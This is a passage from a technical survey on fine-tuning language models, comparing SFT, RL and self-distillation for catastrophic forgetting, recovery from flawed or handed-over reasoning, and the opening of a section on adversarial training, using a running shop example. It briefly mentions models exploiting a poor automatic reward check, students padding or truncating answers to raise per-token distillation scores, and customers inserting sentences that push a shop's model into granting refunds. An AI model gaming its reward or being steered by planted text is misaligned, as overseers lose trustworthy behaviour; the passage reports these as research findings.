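The usual explanation starts from the two directions of KL divergence. Suppose that when a kettle is faulty, the staff offer a replacement or a full refund about equally often, and almost never a half refund, so their behaviour has two peaks. The table compares this behaviour with two models, one that spreads its offers evenly and one that nearly always offers a replacement.

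| | Replacement | Half refund | Full refund | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (target) | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | – | – |
| Even model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| One-offer model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL, from the target to the model, heavily penalises the one-offer model for giving too little probability to full refunds. Reverse KL, from the model to the target, penalises the even model more than the one-offer model, because the even model offers half refunds. Researchers therefore call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

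SFT minimises forward KL, because it raises the probability of answers drawn from the target distribution. RL with a penalty for drifting from the starting model minimises reverse KL. Its target is the starting model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then normalised, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

RL is mode-seeking, so it could forget more by abandoning an old peak for a new one. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found that whether this happens depends on the shape of the starting model's distribution. They simulated a target distribution with a large peak for old abilities and a small one for the new task, and measured the model's overlap with each from 0 to 1.

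A model with a single peak had to move that peak to learn the new task. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model already had a second, smaller peak, reverse KL moved that peak to the new task and left the old peak almost intact, while under forward KL the model lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old peak. Reverse KL still caused forgetting when the second peak started further from the new task.

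Chen and colleagues argue that real language models resemble the two-peak case because they already produce many kinds of text. That is plausible, but the simulation can't establish it.

### *RL's Razor* and the distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its starting point. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some with SFT and some with RL, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between scores on the new task and scores on unrelated tests. RL left the scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting, and larger Qwen models showed the same trade-off.

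They then looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. The best predictor was the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task, so a developer can calculate it without data from the old tasks.

The often-quoted finding that KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96) comes from a toy experiment. A three-layer network learned to label handwritten digits as odd or even, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Forgetting meant losing the ability to recognise clothing. In the language-model experiments, KL explained 71% of the variation, which is still a strong relation.

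An example shows why RL would stay close to the original model. Suppose the shop's model answers a refund question correctly in its usual wording 30% of the time, correctly in staff shorthand 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling leaves 75% usual wording and 25% shorthand, with a KL divergence from the original of ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. No other mixture of correct answers is closer. Training only on the staff's shorthand could also make every answer correct, but the KL divergence would be ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

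Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct solution closest to the starting model. They acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet these assumptions. In the proof, closeness is the KL divergence from the trained model to the starting one, but KL in the opposite direction best predicted forgetting. This difference hardly matters in the toy experiment, where the direction used in the proof still predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.93.

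Two further experiments suggest that a model can limit forgetting without training on its own samples. In the toy setting, the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour and used them for ordinary SFT, which caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. The researchers conclude that forgetting depends on which solution the model learns, and that sampling from the model is one way to find a solution close to its existing behaviour.

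### Isolating the effect of fresh samples

Chen and colleagues compared SFT and RL on four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For SFT, they used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For RL, they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are typical. "Loss" is the average fall, in percentage points, on tasks outside training, so a negative loss is an improvement.

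| Trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, a simpler method that does not compare answers within a group, reduced the gains on the target task but kept forgetting low. This left on-policy data, sampled from the model as it trains, as the likely reason the models kept their other abilities.

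Their comparison of three kinds of SFT supports this more directly, because it doesn't involve RL. The first trained on the larger model's answers, the second on correct answers that the model itself wrote before training, and the third on new answers that the current model wrote at the start of each pass through the data. Only the third reached good accuracy on the trained task with little or no forgetting. Refreshing the samples once per pass was enough, and this takes much less compute than sampling at every step.

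Training on answers the model had written before training began gave surprisingly little protection against forgetting. After training on general knowledge, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks with its own initial answers and 28.9 with the larger model's. Familiar wording, as measured by low perplexity, is therefore not enough by itself to prevent forgetting. A learning rate ten times lower reduced the forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task.

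The paper's results also cast doubt on KL as a general measure of forgetting. Across all its models, methods and tasks, KL from the starting model had only a 0.52 correlation with drops in performance on other tasks. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had a KL of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points after GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, but had a KL of only 3.0 and lost 14.0 points after SFT on its own initial answers to general-knowledge questions. Comparisons within one task are safer, since the scale of KL seems to vary greatly between tasks.

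### Self-distillation, step by step

RL needs a way to score answers, and the shop may have only its staff's replies. In January 2026, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, described a method for this case, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). The same model acts as student and teacher, but only the teacher sees an example answer. For the shop, training would work like this:

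1. The student receives a customer's email and writes a reply.
2. The teacher receives the same email and the staff's reply, with an instruction to answer in its own words.
3. The teacher doesn't write anything. It reads the student's reply and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, and the process repeats with another email.

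Suppose the student has written "You can return it within" and gives "14" a probability of 0.7 and "30" a probability of 0.2. The teacher, which has seen the staff's reply, gives "14" a probability of 0.1 and "30" a probability of 0.8. Training makes "30" more likely and "14" less likely. The researchers show that this amounts to RL with a reward of ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability) for each token. Here the reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, for "30" and ln(0.1/0.7), or −1.95, for "14".

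The method works only if an example makes the model a better teacher without changing its behaviour too much. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of tool-use questions without an example and 100% with one. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's solutions and found valid reasoning in all of them, so the teacher wasn't just copying the example. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT on the same examples.

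In a test of new knowledge, Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on facts about natural disasters in 2025. It answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly after SDFT and 80% after SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after SFT. The untrained model, when given the right article, scored 91% on direct questions and 100% on indirect ones.

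SDFT also preserved earlier skills when one model learned three tasks in sequence, whereas the model trained with SFT lost each skill when it moved to the next task. On tool use, distilling from the same teacher on a fixed set of the teacher's answers did worse than SDFT, which suggests that fresh student samples contributed to the gain.

SFT and SDFT differed most when Olmo 3 7B Think, a model that reasons at length, was trained on medical answers without reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses by only 9%.

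SDFT takes about four times as long as SFT. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it did worse than SFT because the model learned too little from the examples to be a useful teacher, but it beat SFT by four points at 7 billion parameters and seven at 14 billion. Because the teacher was given a text that the student was not, the student sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text". Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

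### Self-distillation that forgot more than RL

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SDPO, a related method whose teacher is given feedback or a correct solution. They trained a model on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn, and compared SDPO with GRPO, which also uses the model's own samples.

SDPO learned faster at first, reaching 56.4% on maths against GRPO's 44.7%. But after all four stages its maths score had fallen to 34.4%, barely above the original 32.7%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. In that run the teacher stayed frozen. When the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's at every step, the model collapsed after the third stage and its scores stayed near zero. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

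One cause is a feedback loop: the student develops an odd habit, the weight updates copy it into the teacher, and the teacher then reinforces it in the student. Larger, less frequent updates to the teacher helped. After maths training alone, updating the teacher by 5% at every step gave an average score of 65.3% over five tests, while making roughly the same total change once every ten steps gave 71.8%.

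The theory in *RL's Razor* suggests another cause. A right-or-wrong reward accepts any correct answer, so the model can keep its usual way of reaching one. A teacher that has seen a particular solution also favours that solution's steps and formatting. Wang and colleagues proved that this preference moves the target further from the starting model than is necessary for the same success rate, unless the teacher exactly matches the closest solution.

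The experiments show that on-policy data doesn't guarantee retention. They are weaker evidence against SDFT, because they didn't include it and its teacher uses different information.

### Learning rate and the direction of KL

Comparisons of SFT with RL change the data, the loss and the source of feedback at the same time. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) separated these factors by distilling 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into a 1-billion-parameter student. The study varied the source of the answers, the direction of the per-token KL divergence and the learning rate, and kept the rest of the training fixed.

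The source of the answers made little difference to the best average accuracy on the trained tasks, which was 72% with the student's answers and 73% with the teacher's. Forward KL scored 71% to 73% in every combination, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. Average scores on other tests changed by at most 1.3 points at a rate of 0.00001, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 0.00005. In a further test on arithmetic puzzles, the student forgot slightly less when trained on the teacher's answers than on its own in nearly every comparison at matched learning rates, the opposite of what the on-policy account predicts.

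The gradients help explain why reverse KL is fragile. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5, the student gives it 0.001, and there is only one other token. Forward KL raises the token's score with a gradient of 0.499, the difference between the two probabilities. The reverse KL gradient has the student's probability as a factor, so it is only about 0.007. A student trained with reverse KL therefore learns very slowly to use a token to which it gives a very low probability. This may also be why SDFT worked best with forward KL, even though its theory implies using reverse KL.

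On-policy data did help in some tests. Students trained on their own answers to puzzles with three numbers scored 10 to 15 points higher on harder puzzles with four, although the advantage didn't reliably persist after later RL. When the teacher reasoned in Spanish, the student stayed mostly in English only if it was trained on its own answers with reverse KL. The study's students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and its main tasks needed short answers, which give errors little chance to compound.

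### Merging several teachers

Developers increasingly train separate specialists from one starting model and then combine them by distillation. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) compared on-policy and off-policy distillation for this purpose, using four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They tuned each method separately and kept only successful teacher answers for SFT.

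With Qwen3 8B, every distillation method recovered 97% to 99% of the teachers' gains. On-policy distillation used 15 to 23 times as many GPU hours as SFT, not counting the generation of the teachers' answers. Across all four models, scores on other tasks fell by an average of 3.6 points with SFT and 2.5 with on-policy distillation.

They also repeated four published comparisons that had favoured on-policy distillation, and the advantage shrank in all of them. In one, it fell from 34.3 points to 2.8 once SFT had a suitable learning rate and filtered data. Poorly tuned SFT can therefore exaggerate the advantage of on-policy training.

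But the methods' results differed when the teachers were larger than the student. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter student learning three tasks that involve acting in simulated environments.

| Teachers | Method | Share of teachers' gains recovered | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | SFT | 98.3% | −5.4 |
| 1.7B | On-policy | 96.8% | −2.1 |
| 8B | SFT | 99.3% | −14.8 |
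| 8B | On-policy | 73.3% | −3.3 |

SFT learned nearly everything the larger teachers could offer but did much more damage elsewhere. On-policy distillation limited the damage and learned less.

The two directions of KL also combine teachers differently. Di and colleagues proved that minimising the average forward KL gives the arithmetic mean of the teachers' distributions, while reverse KL gives a rescaled geometric mean. Suppose there are two possible answers, and an expert teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.99 while two other teachers give it 0.5. The arithmetic mean is 0.66 and the rescaled geometric mean is 0.82, so reverse KL keeps more of the expert's confidence. If one of the other two teachers is instead confidently wrong and gives the right answer 0.0001, the means become 0.50 and 0.18, so one bad teacher can largely cancel the expert's influence under reverse KL.

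### When the strongest teacher is the worst

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, trained Qwen3 1.7B Base with four teachers. The student of the most capable teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with RL, learned the least, and its accuracy on a hard maths contest stayed near 2% throughout. The best student had a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained in the same way.

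The paper's explanation is based on how the teacher rates the student's own answers. Each answer's score is the teacher's log probability minus the student's, averaged over all the tokens. The average score for wrong answers is then subtracted from the average for correct ones. If correct answers average −0.1 and wrong ones −0.4, the difference is +0.3, and the teacher is steering the student towards correct answers. For the strongest teacher, the difference was persistently negative, so its ratings favoured the student's wrong answers.

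A student can also raise its average score per token without giving better answers. A wrong answer with a total score of −20 over 100 tokens averages −0.2, but adding 900 tokens that score zero raises the average to −0.02. In some runs, answers grew until they reached the length limit, while in others students wrote a safe opening sentence and stopped. Limiting extreme token scores prevented both problems.

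### What could reconcile the findings

How far the answers are from what the student would write may matter more than who wrote them, which would explain much of the disagreement. When teacher and student share a starting model, the teacher's answers are already fairly close to the student's, so fresh samples from the student add little. When the teacher is larger and writes differently, SFT moves the student further from its starting point, and sampling from the student limits that shift. This explanation fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that SFT on low-KL labels caused very little forgetting.

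The learning rate explains part of the remaining difference, but not all of it. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B at half Piskorz and colleagues' lower rate, and SFT still lowered its scores on other tasks by 28 to 39 points. Larger models often need lower rates, and the two studies used different tests of forgetting, so nobody has yet isolated the reason.

The training signal matters too. GRPO and SDPO both use fresh samples, but GRPO rewards whole answers, while SDPO moves the model's prediction for each token towards that of a teacher given a solution. The number of tasks may also matter, because SDPO's worst losses appeared only after several stages.

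On this evidence, training on the model's own samples is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent forgetting. It is most useful when the only other available answers differ greatly from the model's own output.

### An order of choices for the shop

The shop should begin with SFT on the best source of answers it has found, because this is the cheapest option and is often sufficient. It should try at least four or five learning rates. If several work equally well on emails, the lowest is probably safest.

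The shop can also track KL divergence from the starting model. The original model writes replies to 500 held-out emails. For each reply, the shop subtracts the trained model's log probability from the original model's, then averages the results. A sharp rise in this average is a warning, but the shop still needs its tests on unrelated tasks because KL alone doesn't reliably predict forgetting.

If SFT causes too much forgetting, the next step is to generate new samples at the start of each pass through the data. The current model answers the training emails, staff or a program check the replies, and the model trains on the approved ones. Full RL makes sense only if the shop has a reliable automatic check, because a model will learn to exploit a poor one.

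If the shop has no such check, it could use SDFT with a model of about 7 billion parameters or more. It should first confirm that the model writes better replies when shown a similar staff reply. It should also compare a frozen teacher with one that it updates occasionally, and stop training if replies suddenly become much longer, shorter or more repetitive.

On-policy distillation from the larger model comes last because it costs the most and needs that model's token probabilities, which its provider may not supply. Before trying it, the shop can have staff grade 100 of the small model's replies and check that the larger model scores the correct ones higher than the wrong ones. If it doesn't, a smaller, weaker teacher that does is a better choice.

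If a trained model does well on emails but has lost other abilities, the shop can also average its weights with those of the original model. Wang and colleagues did this, with equal weighting, for a model trained on maths with SDPO. Its score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the original model's 62.9%, but it lost some of its gains in maths. Averaging takes minutes, so the shop can try it before paying for another training run.

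## Training a model to continue from flawed or unfamiliar reasoning

A model trained on its own samples is trained on answers it wrote entirely itself, but in use, models increasingly continue from text they did not write. A model that uses tools reads search results and program output in the middle of its reasoning, and developers hand half-finished tasks from one model to another. For example, the shop's small model might start on a refund, get stuck, and pass everything it has written to the larger model. In this section, "out-of-distribution" text is text that the model would be unlikely to write in response to the question it is working on.

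### Two tests of continuing from inserted text

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Their first test, recoverability, measures whether a model can get back on track after a distraction:

1. The model answers a question that it can already solve.
2. The researchers keep the first part of its reasoning, from none of it up to 80%.
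3. They add the words "Wait. Let me think", followed by the first fifth of the same model's reasoning about a different question.
4. The model continues from there, and they check its answer to the original question.

In the shop example, this is like a model working on a kettle refund when its notes switch to a late toaster delivery. If it carries on about the toaster, its answer will be wrong, so nobody has to check that the distraction is misleading. The distraction is in the model's own style, and only its position is unusual. When Li and Goyal used distractions from five other models instead, most scores changed by less than five points.

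The second test, guidability, measures whether a model can build on a correct start. It uses questions that the model solves at most once in eight attempts. The researchers begin the tested model's answer with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning and let the tested model finish.

### How the 15 models did

On 200 maths questions that every model had solved in all eight attempts, the models recovered from the distraction 74.9% of the time on average. The coding average was 59.1%. These are some of the maths results:

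| Model | Average on maths benchmarks | Recovery, all positions | Recovery, distraction at the start | Correct with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 6.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% | 8.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% | 32.5% | Not tested |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% | Not tested |

AM-Thinking-32B had the best benchmark average of all 15 models and the second-worst recovery. Li and Goyal say that stronger models are often more fragile. Their maths results support the weaker claim that benchmark scores don't predict recovery. The correlation between the two is about −0.2, and it disappears without AM-Thinking-32B. For coding it is about −0.4, which is still weak evidence with only 14 models.

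Models recovered least often from distractions placed at the start, before they had written anything about their own question. Models usually begin by restating the question, so Li and Goyal repeated the test but always kept the model's first paragraph. R1-Qwen-32B's recovery from the earliest distraction rose from 21.0% to 74.5%, and AM-Thinking-32B's average rose from 33.4% to 57.1%. Some of the failures may therefore come from losing track of which question to answer, a milder fault than being unable to reject bad reasoning.

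### Can a model use a correct start?

Guidance helped very little on the hardest maths questions. No model got more than 9.2% right on the shared set, which contained questions that all ten tested models could rarely or never solve. The five strongest models were excluded because they left too few questions unsolved.

When each model had its own set of difficult questions, the scores were higher, at 20% to 35%. But on average 18.6% of the guiding texts already contained the correct answer. With guidance, the models scored at least 98% on questions they could solve alone. Li and Goyal conclude that an unfamiliar style does not hold the models back. That result shows only that the unfamiliar text did no harm, because a model that can solve the question can also ignore the guiding text.

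In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found more benefit from partial reasoning. They gave four weaker models increasing portions of a stronger model's reasoning on AIME, a US maths contest. In 494 cases, the start of the stronger model's reasoning led a weaker model to the correct answer on a question it couldn't solve alone, even though that start didn't yet contain the answer. About half of these starts suggested an approach, and most of the others supplied intermediate results.

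The two studies can both be right, since Li and Goyal selected their shared questions for being too hard for every model tested. A good start probably helps most with questions that are only slightly too hard for a model.

### Handing over a half-finished task

The tests above insert text artificially. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, studied real handovers between agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from GitHub. They paired a cheap model with a stronger one from the same company (Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol) and switched models partway through each task. The second model always started from the edited files. It also received either the full record of the first model's work or none of it.

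The table shows how much of the quality gap between the weaker and stronger models each handover closed. A score of 0% means no better than the weaker model alone, and 100% means as good as the stronger one.

| Direction | Second model receives | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker to stronger | Files and full record | 47% | 36% |
| Weaker to stronger | Files only | 64% | 84% |
| Stronger to weaker | Files and full record | 50% | 79% |
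| Stronger to weaker | Files only | 28% | 53% |

Continuing from the other model's record hurt the stronger model and helped the weaker one. For Claude, discarding the first attempt completely worked better. Restarting with Opus solved 79.2% of tasks at $0.90 per task, including the cost of the abandoned work, while continuing from the full record solved 69.2% at $1.61 per task.

The burden depends on the task. In a web-research test, the stronger GPT model closed 95.8% of the gap even with the full record, perhaps because search results are useful regardless of which model found them. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) reports early evidence that one model can often continue another's maths reasoning if both are from the same family.

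### How training makes a model fragile

The 15 models differ in too many ways to show why some recover better than others. Li and Goyal therefore trained their own small models on maths and changed one thing at a time.

Li and Goyal first examined the teacher's effect by training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on correct solutions from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The students reached similar benchmark scores, but those trained on AM-Thinking-32B's solutions recovered from distractions significantly less often. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. A teacher's fragility can therefore pass to its students through correct solutions alone, so filtering for correctness can't remove it. (A later section covers other traits that pass from one model to another.) Li and Goyal suggest that the weakness lies in the style of reasoning, but they did not identify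 which feature of the text transmits it.

They then continued training the fragile students with RL. Recovery rose by between 15.3% and 28.9%, while benchmark scores rose by between 5.4% and 7.6%, and the students caught up with those of the other two teachers. By then, more supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had stopped helping. They attribute the difference to SFT showing a model only successful solutions, the same gap that lets errors build up in imitation learning, whereas RL also exposes the model to its own failures and rewards it for escaping them. This explanation is plausible but untested. RL does not guarantee good recovery, because AM-Thinking-32B had itself been trained with RL on 54,000 maths and coding questions.

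LIMO-32B, the model with the worst recovery, had trained on only 817 carefully chosen examples. Li and Goyal's last experiment compared training sets of 600 and about 800 selected examples with sets of more than 8,000. The small sets didn't always lead to worse recovery, but recovery varied widely between checkpoints with similar benchmark scores. A developer who uses a small training set and picks a checkpoint by benchmark score alone could therefore end up with one that recovers poorly.

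### Starting reinforcement learning partway through an answer

Ordinary RL gives a model some practice at recovering from mistakes, but only those it happens to make. Three methods from 2026 instead start the model partway through an answer and base the reward on whether the final answer is correct.

The reason for doing this is that GRPO and similar methods learn nothing from a question if all the sampled answers are right or all are wrong. If the model succeeds with probability p, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

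√(p(1 − p))

If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the standard deviation of the scores is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of answers that are right. This is 0.5 when half the answers are right, but only 0.09 when 127 out of 128 are. Starting from flawed reasoning makes an easy question harder, and starting from good reasoning makes a nearly impossible one easier, so either can bring p closer to one half.

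| | Failure-prefix conditioning | DenoiseRL | PrefixRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the prefix | The model's own rare wrong answers | A weaker model's wrong answers | Correct solutions that the current model would rarely write |
| Questions | Ones it nearly always solves | A general set of maths problems | Ones it almost never solves |
| Length of the prefix | Chosen so that about half the continuations succeed | Adjusted during training towards 75% success | 40% to 80% of the solution |
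| Purpose | Practice at recovering | Practice at recovering | Reaching a reward at all |

*DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a problem about a school that has between 150 and 200 students. If one student is absent, the rest can be divided equally into six sections. The task is to add up all the possible enrolments.

The weaker model correctly writes the number of students as 6k + 1. It then tries k = 17, gets 103, and states that 103 is between 150 and 200. After more errors of this kind, it settles on 193 and 199 and gives their sum, 392. The training prompt consists of the question and this flawed text.

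The model being trained continues from there. In the published example, it goes back to the condition and finds that k must be between 25 and 33. The possible numbers are 151, 157 and so on up to 199, and their sum is 1,575.

Suppose the model writes 16 continuations and 12 of them reach the correct answer, 1,575. Under GRPO's usual scaling, each correct continuation gets a weight of √(0.25/0.75) = +0.58, and each wrong one gets −√(0.75/0.25) = −1.73. The update makes the correct continuations more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

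The update leaves out the prefix tokens, which the model only reads as context. Training on a flawed prefix would teach the model to write errors such as "103 is between 150 and 200". The update also needs to leave out correct prefixes, because the model gives them such low probability that training on them directly can make RL unstable or make the model's output so uniform that it stops exploring.

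The same masking works without RL. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes supervised training on corrected continuations that leaves the flawed prefix out of the loss. *Self-ReSET* (2026) applies the RL version to safety, with training that starts from the model's own unsafe reasoning.

### Failed prefixes and what they cost

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved 82.6% of its training problems. They sampled 128 answers to each problem and selected the 2,147 problems with one to seven wrong answers. For each, they took one wrong answer, cut it off at nine points and kept the prefix from which the model's success rate was closest to 50%. A variant that needed less computation kept the first half of each wrong answer.

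Ordinary RL on these problems raised the average score on five maths tests from 40.6% to only 40.7%. Training with failed prefixes raised it to 44.5%, and the variant that needs less compute raised it to 44.3%. Training on the same number of new, moderately difficult problems gave 44.0%, or 44.4% with a higher limit on answer length, so problems that seem used up can be about as useful as new ones.

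They then tested recovery on 131 questions by giving each model the first 30% of one of its own wrong answers, and repeated the test with correct answers:

| Model | No prefix | 30% of a wrong answer | 30% of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 38.3% (−12.0) | 70.3% (+20.0) |
| Trained on new problems | 53.1% | 36.2% (−16.9) | 72.2% (+19.1) |
| Failed prefixes, chosen length | 53.4% | 46.9% (−6.5) | 65.5% (+12.1) |
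| Failed prefixes, first half | 52.9% | 49.6% (−3.3) | 65.2% (+12.3) |

The model trained on new problems had similar accuracy without a prefix but recovered even less well than the original model, so higher accuracy doesn't automatically bring better recovery. Each model continued from its own wrong answers, which weakens the test. If training made mistakes appear later in the answer, the first 30% would be less misleading, and part of the improvement would come from that rather than from better recovery.

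After this training, models make less use of a good start. Kim and colleagues call this trade-off mild, but that depends on how often the start is correct. Compared with the original model, the cheaper variant scores 11.3 points higher after a wrong start and 5.1 points lower after a correct one, so it is better overall unless more than about 69% of starts are correct. A model that mostly receives good starts from a stronger model could perform worse after this training.

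The failed prefixes also become less useful as the model improves. Collecting new ones after 600 training steps raised the average from 44.5% to 45.0%, whereas continuing with the old ones didn't help. Adding the harder problems from the original training set lowered the average to 42.3%, and it is unclear why. Kim and colleagues tested only this small model, and only on maths.

### Wrong prefixes from a weaker model

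A model that rarely fails is an expensive source of failures, so DenoiseRL takes them from a weaker one. Xu and colleagues collected wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and used them to train models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The length of the prefix changes separately for each problem:

new share = old share + 0.2 × (success rate − 0.75)

The share is the fraction of the wrong answer that the model receives, and it stays between 0 and 0.5. The share doesn't change when 12 of 16 continuations are correct. A share of 0.20 would rise to about 0.24 if 15 were correct and fall to 0.15 if 8 were.

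The average over five reasoning tests rose from 39.6% with ordinary GRPO to 42.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 43.0% to 44.9% for the larger model. The 4-billion-parameter model gained less when the prefixes came from wrong answers it had written before RL (40.7%) or consisted of random tokens (40.5%). Since even random tokens helped, about a third of the gain may not depend on realistic mistakes. The model also gained less, reaching only about 40.1%, when the prefix length was a fixed share of 20% instead of being adjusted.

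The gains were larger in ALFWorld, the simulated household. Success in unfamiliar rooms rose from 79.9% to 88.1% when a 7-billion-parameter model practised taking over after a weaker model's actions. Of these experiments, this one is closest to a real handover. However, the tests measure performance on whole tasks, so they are only indirect evidence that the models recover better from inserted errors. Training also took 37% longer per step for the 4-billion-parameter model, mainly because it wrote longer answers.

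### Successful prefixes on problems the model can't solve

*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used prefixes for the opposite problem. The researchers selected 1,000 maths problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts. They kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each, then cut each solution at three random points. Their method, PrefixRL, trains on these 3,000 partly solved problems and the 1,000 originals.

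Training the model only on partly solved problems also improved its accuracy on the original problems, which it had to solve from the start. Setlur and colleagues call this effect back-generalisation. Accuracy improved more slowly when the model was given nearly the whole solution.

The model sometimes departed from the approach in the prefix it was given. On one problem, many prefixes used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's continuations did too. This share fell steadily during training, while a different theorem, initially used in under 2% of continuations, became more common. The model's answers without a prefix changed in the same way.

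With equal compute, including the compute used to find the solutions, PrefixRL's final accuracy on the original training problems was 45 points higher than when SFT on the solutions was followed by RL. Llama's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. Prefixes written by a Qwen model worked about as well for Llama as its own, so unfamiliar text can be useful for a model to continue from even where it is poor text to imitate.

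They also proved that a model that does as well as possible on the original and partly solved problems together does as well as possible on the original problems alone. The proof assumes that the prefixes come from correct solutions that some version of the model could reproduce exactly.

In DenoiseRL's experiments, however, correct prefixes lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 39.6% to 36.6%, probably because the model could already solve many of its problems and a correct start made them too easy to learn from. The right kind of prefix therefore depends on how often the model succeeds without one.

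### What the shop can do

The shop should first find out whether it has a problem. It can take 200 emails that its model reliably answers correctly and insert text at the beginning of the model's reasoning or halfway through. It should try three kinds of text in each position: the model's reasoning about another customer's email, the start of a wrong answer to the same email, and the start of a correct one. The correct starts matter because a model that ignores all inserted text would do well on the other two.

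If the model recovers badly, some remedies need no training. The shop can have the model restate the customer's question before it reads any notes. When the small model gets stuck, the shop can pass the larger one the email and any completed changes to the order, without the small model's reasoning. The shop can also have a model restart from an earlier point in a failed answer. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B often succeeded when it continued from the early part of a failed solution, but its chances dropped sharply once it had to keep more of the text.

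Before using a larger model as a teacher, the shop should give it the same recovery test, because checking its answers for errors won't show whether it has trouble recovering from flawed reasoning. Training with failed prefixes makes sense only if the model will often have to continue from flawed reasoning in use and the shop has the reliable automatic check that any RL needs.

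## Generating examples to resist perturbed and adversarial inputs

A model that recovers well from flawed reasoning can still fail when someone alters its input. The alteration may be accidental, such as a typing error, or deliberate, as when a customer adds a sentence that has previously led a shop's model to grant refunds. Developers can train on altered examples, and can also generate extra unaltered ones to provide more data for this training. In this section, "out-of-distribution" inputs are those whose alterations make them unlike the training data, whether or not a model wrote them.

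### Training on the worst permitted alteration

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A photograph of a frog may look unchanged to a person while a classifier confidently labels it a lorry. Adversarial training, the usual defence, minimises the loss on the worst permitted alteration of each example:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

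Here x is an input, y is its correct label, δ is an alteration, S is the set of permitted alterations, f_θ is the model with weights θ, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training distribution. The inner maximisation searches for the alteration that causes the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In the most common image test, S allows each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

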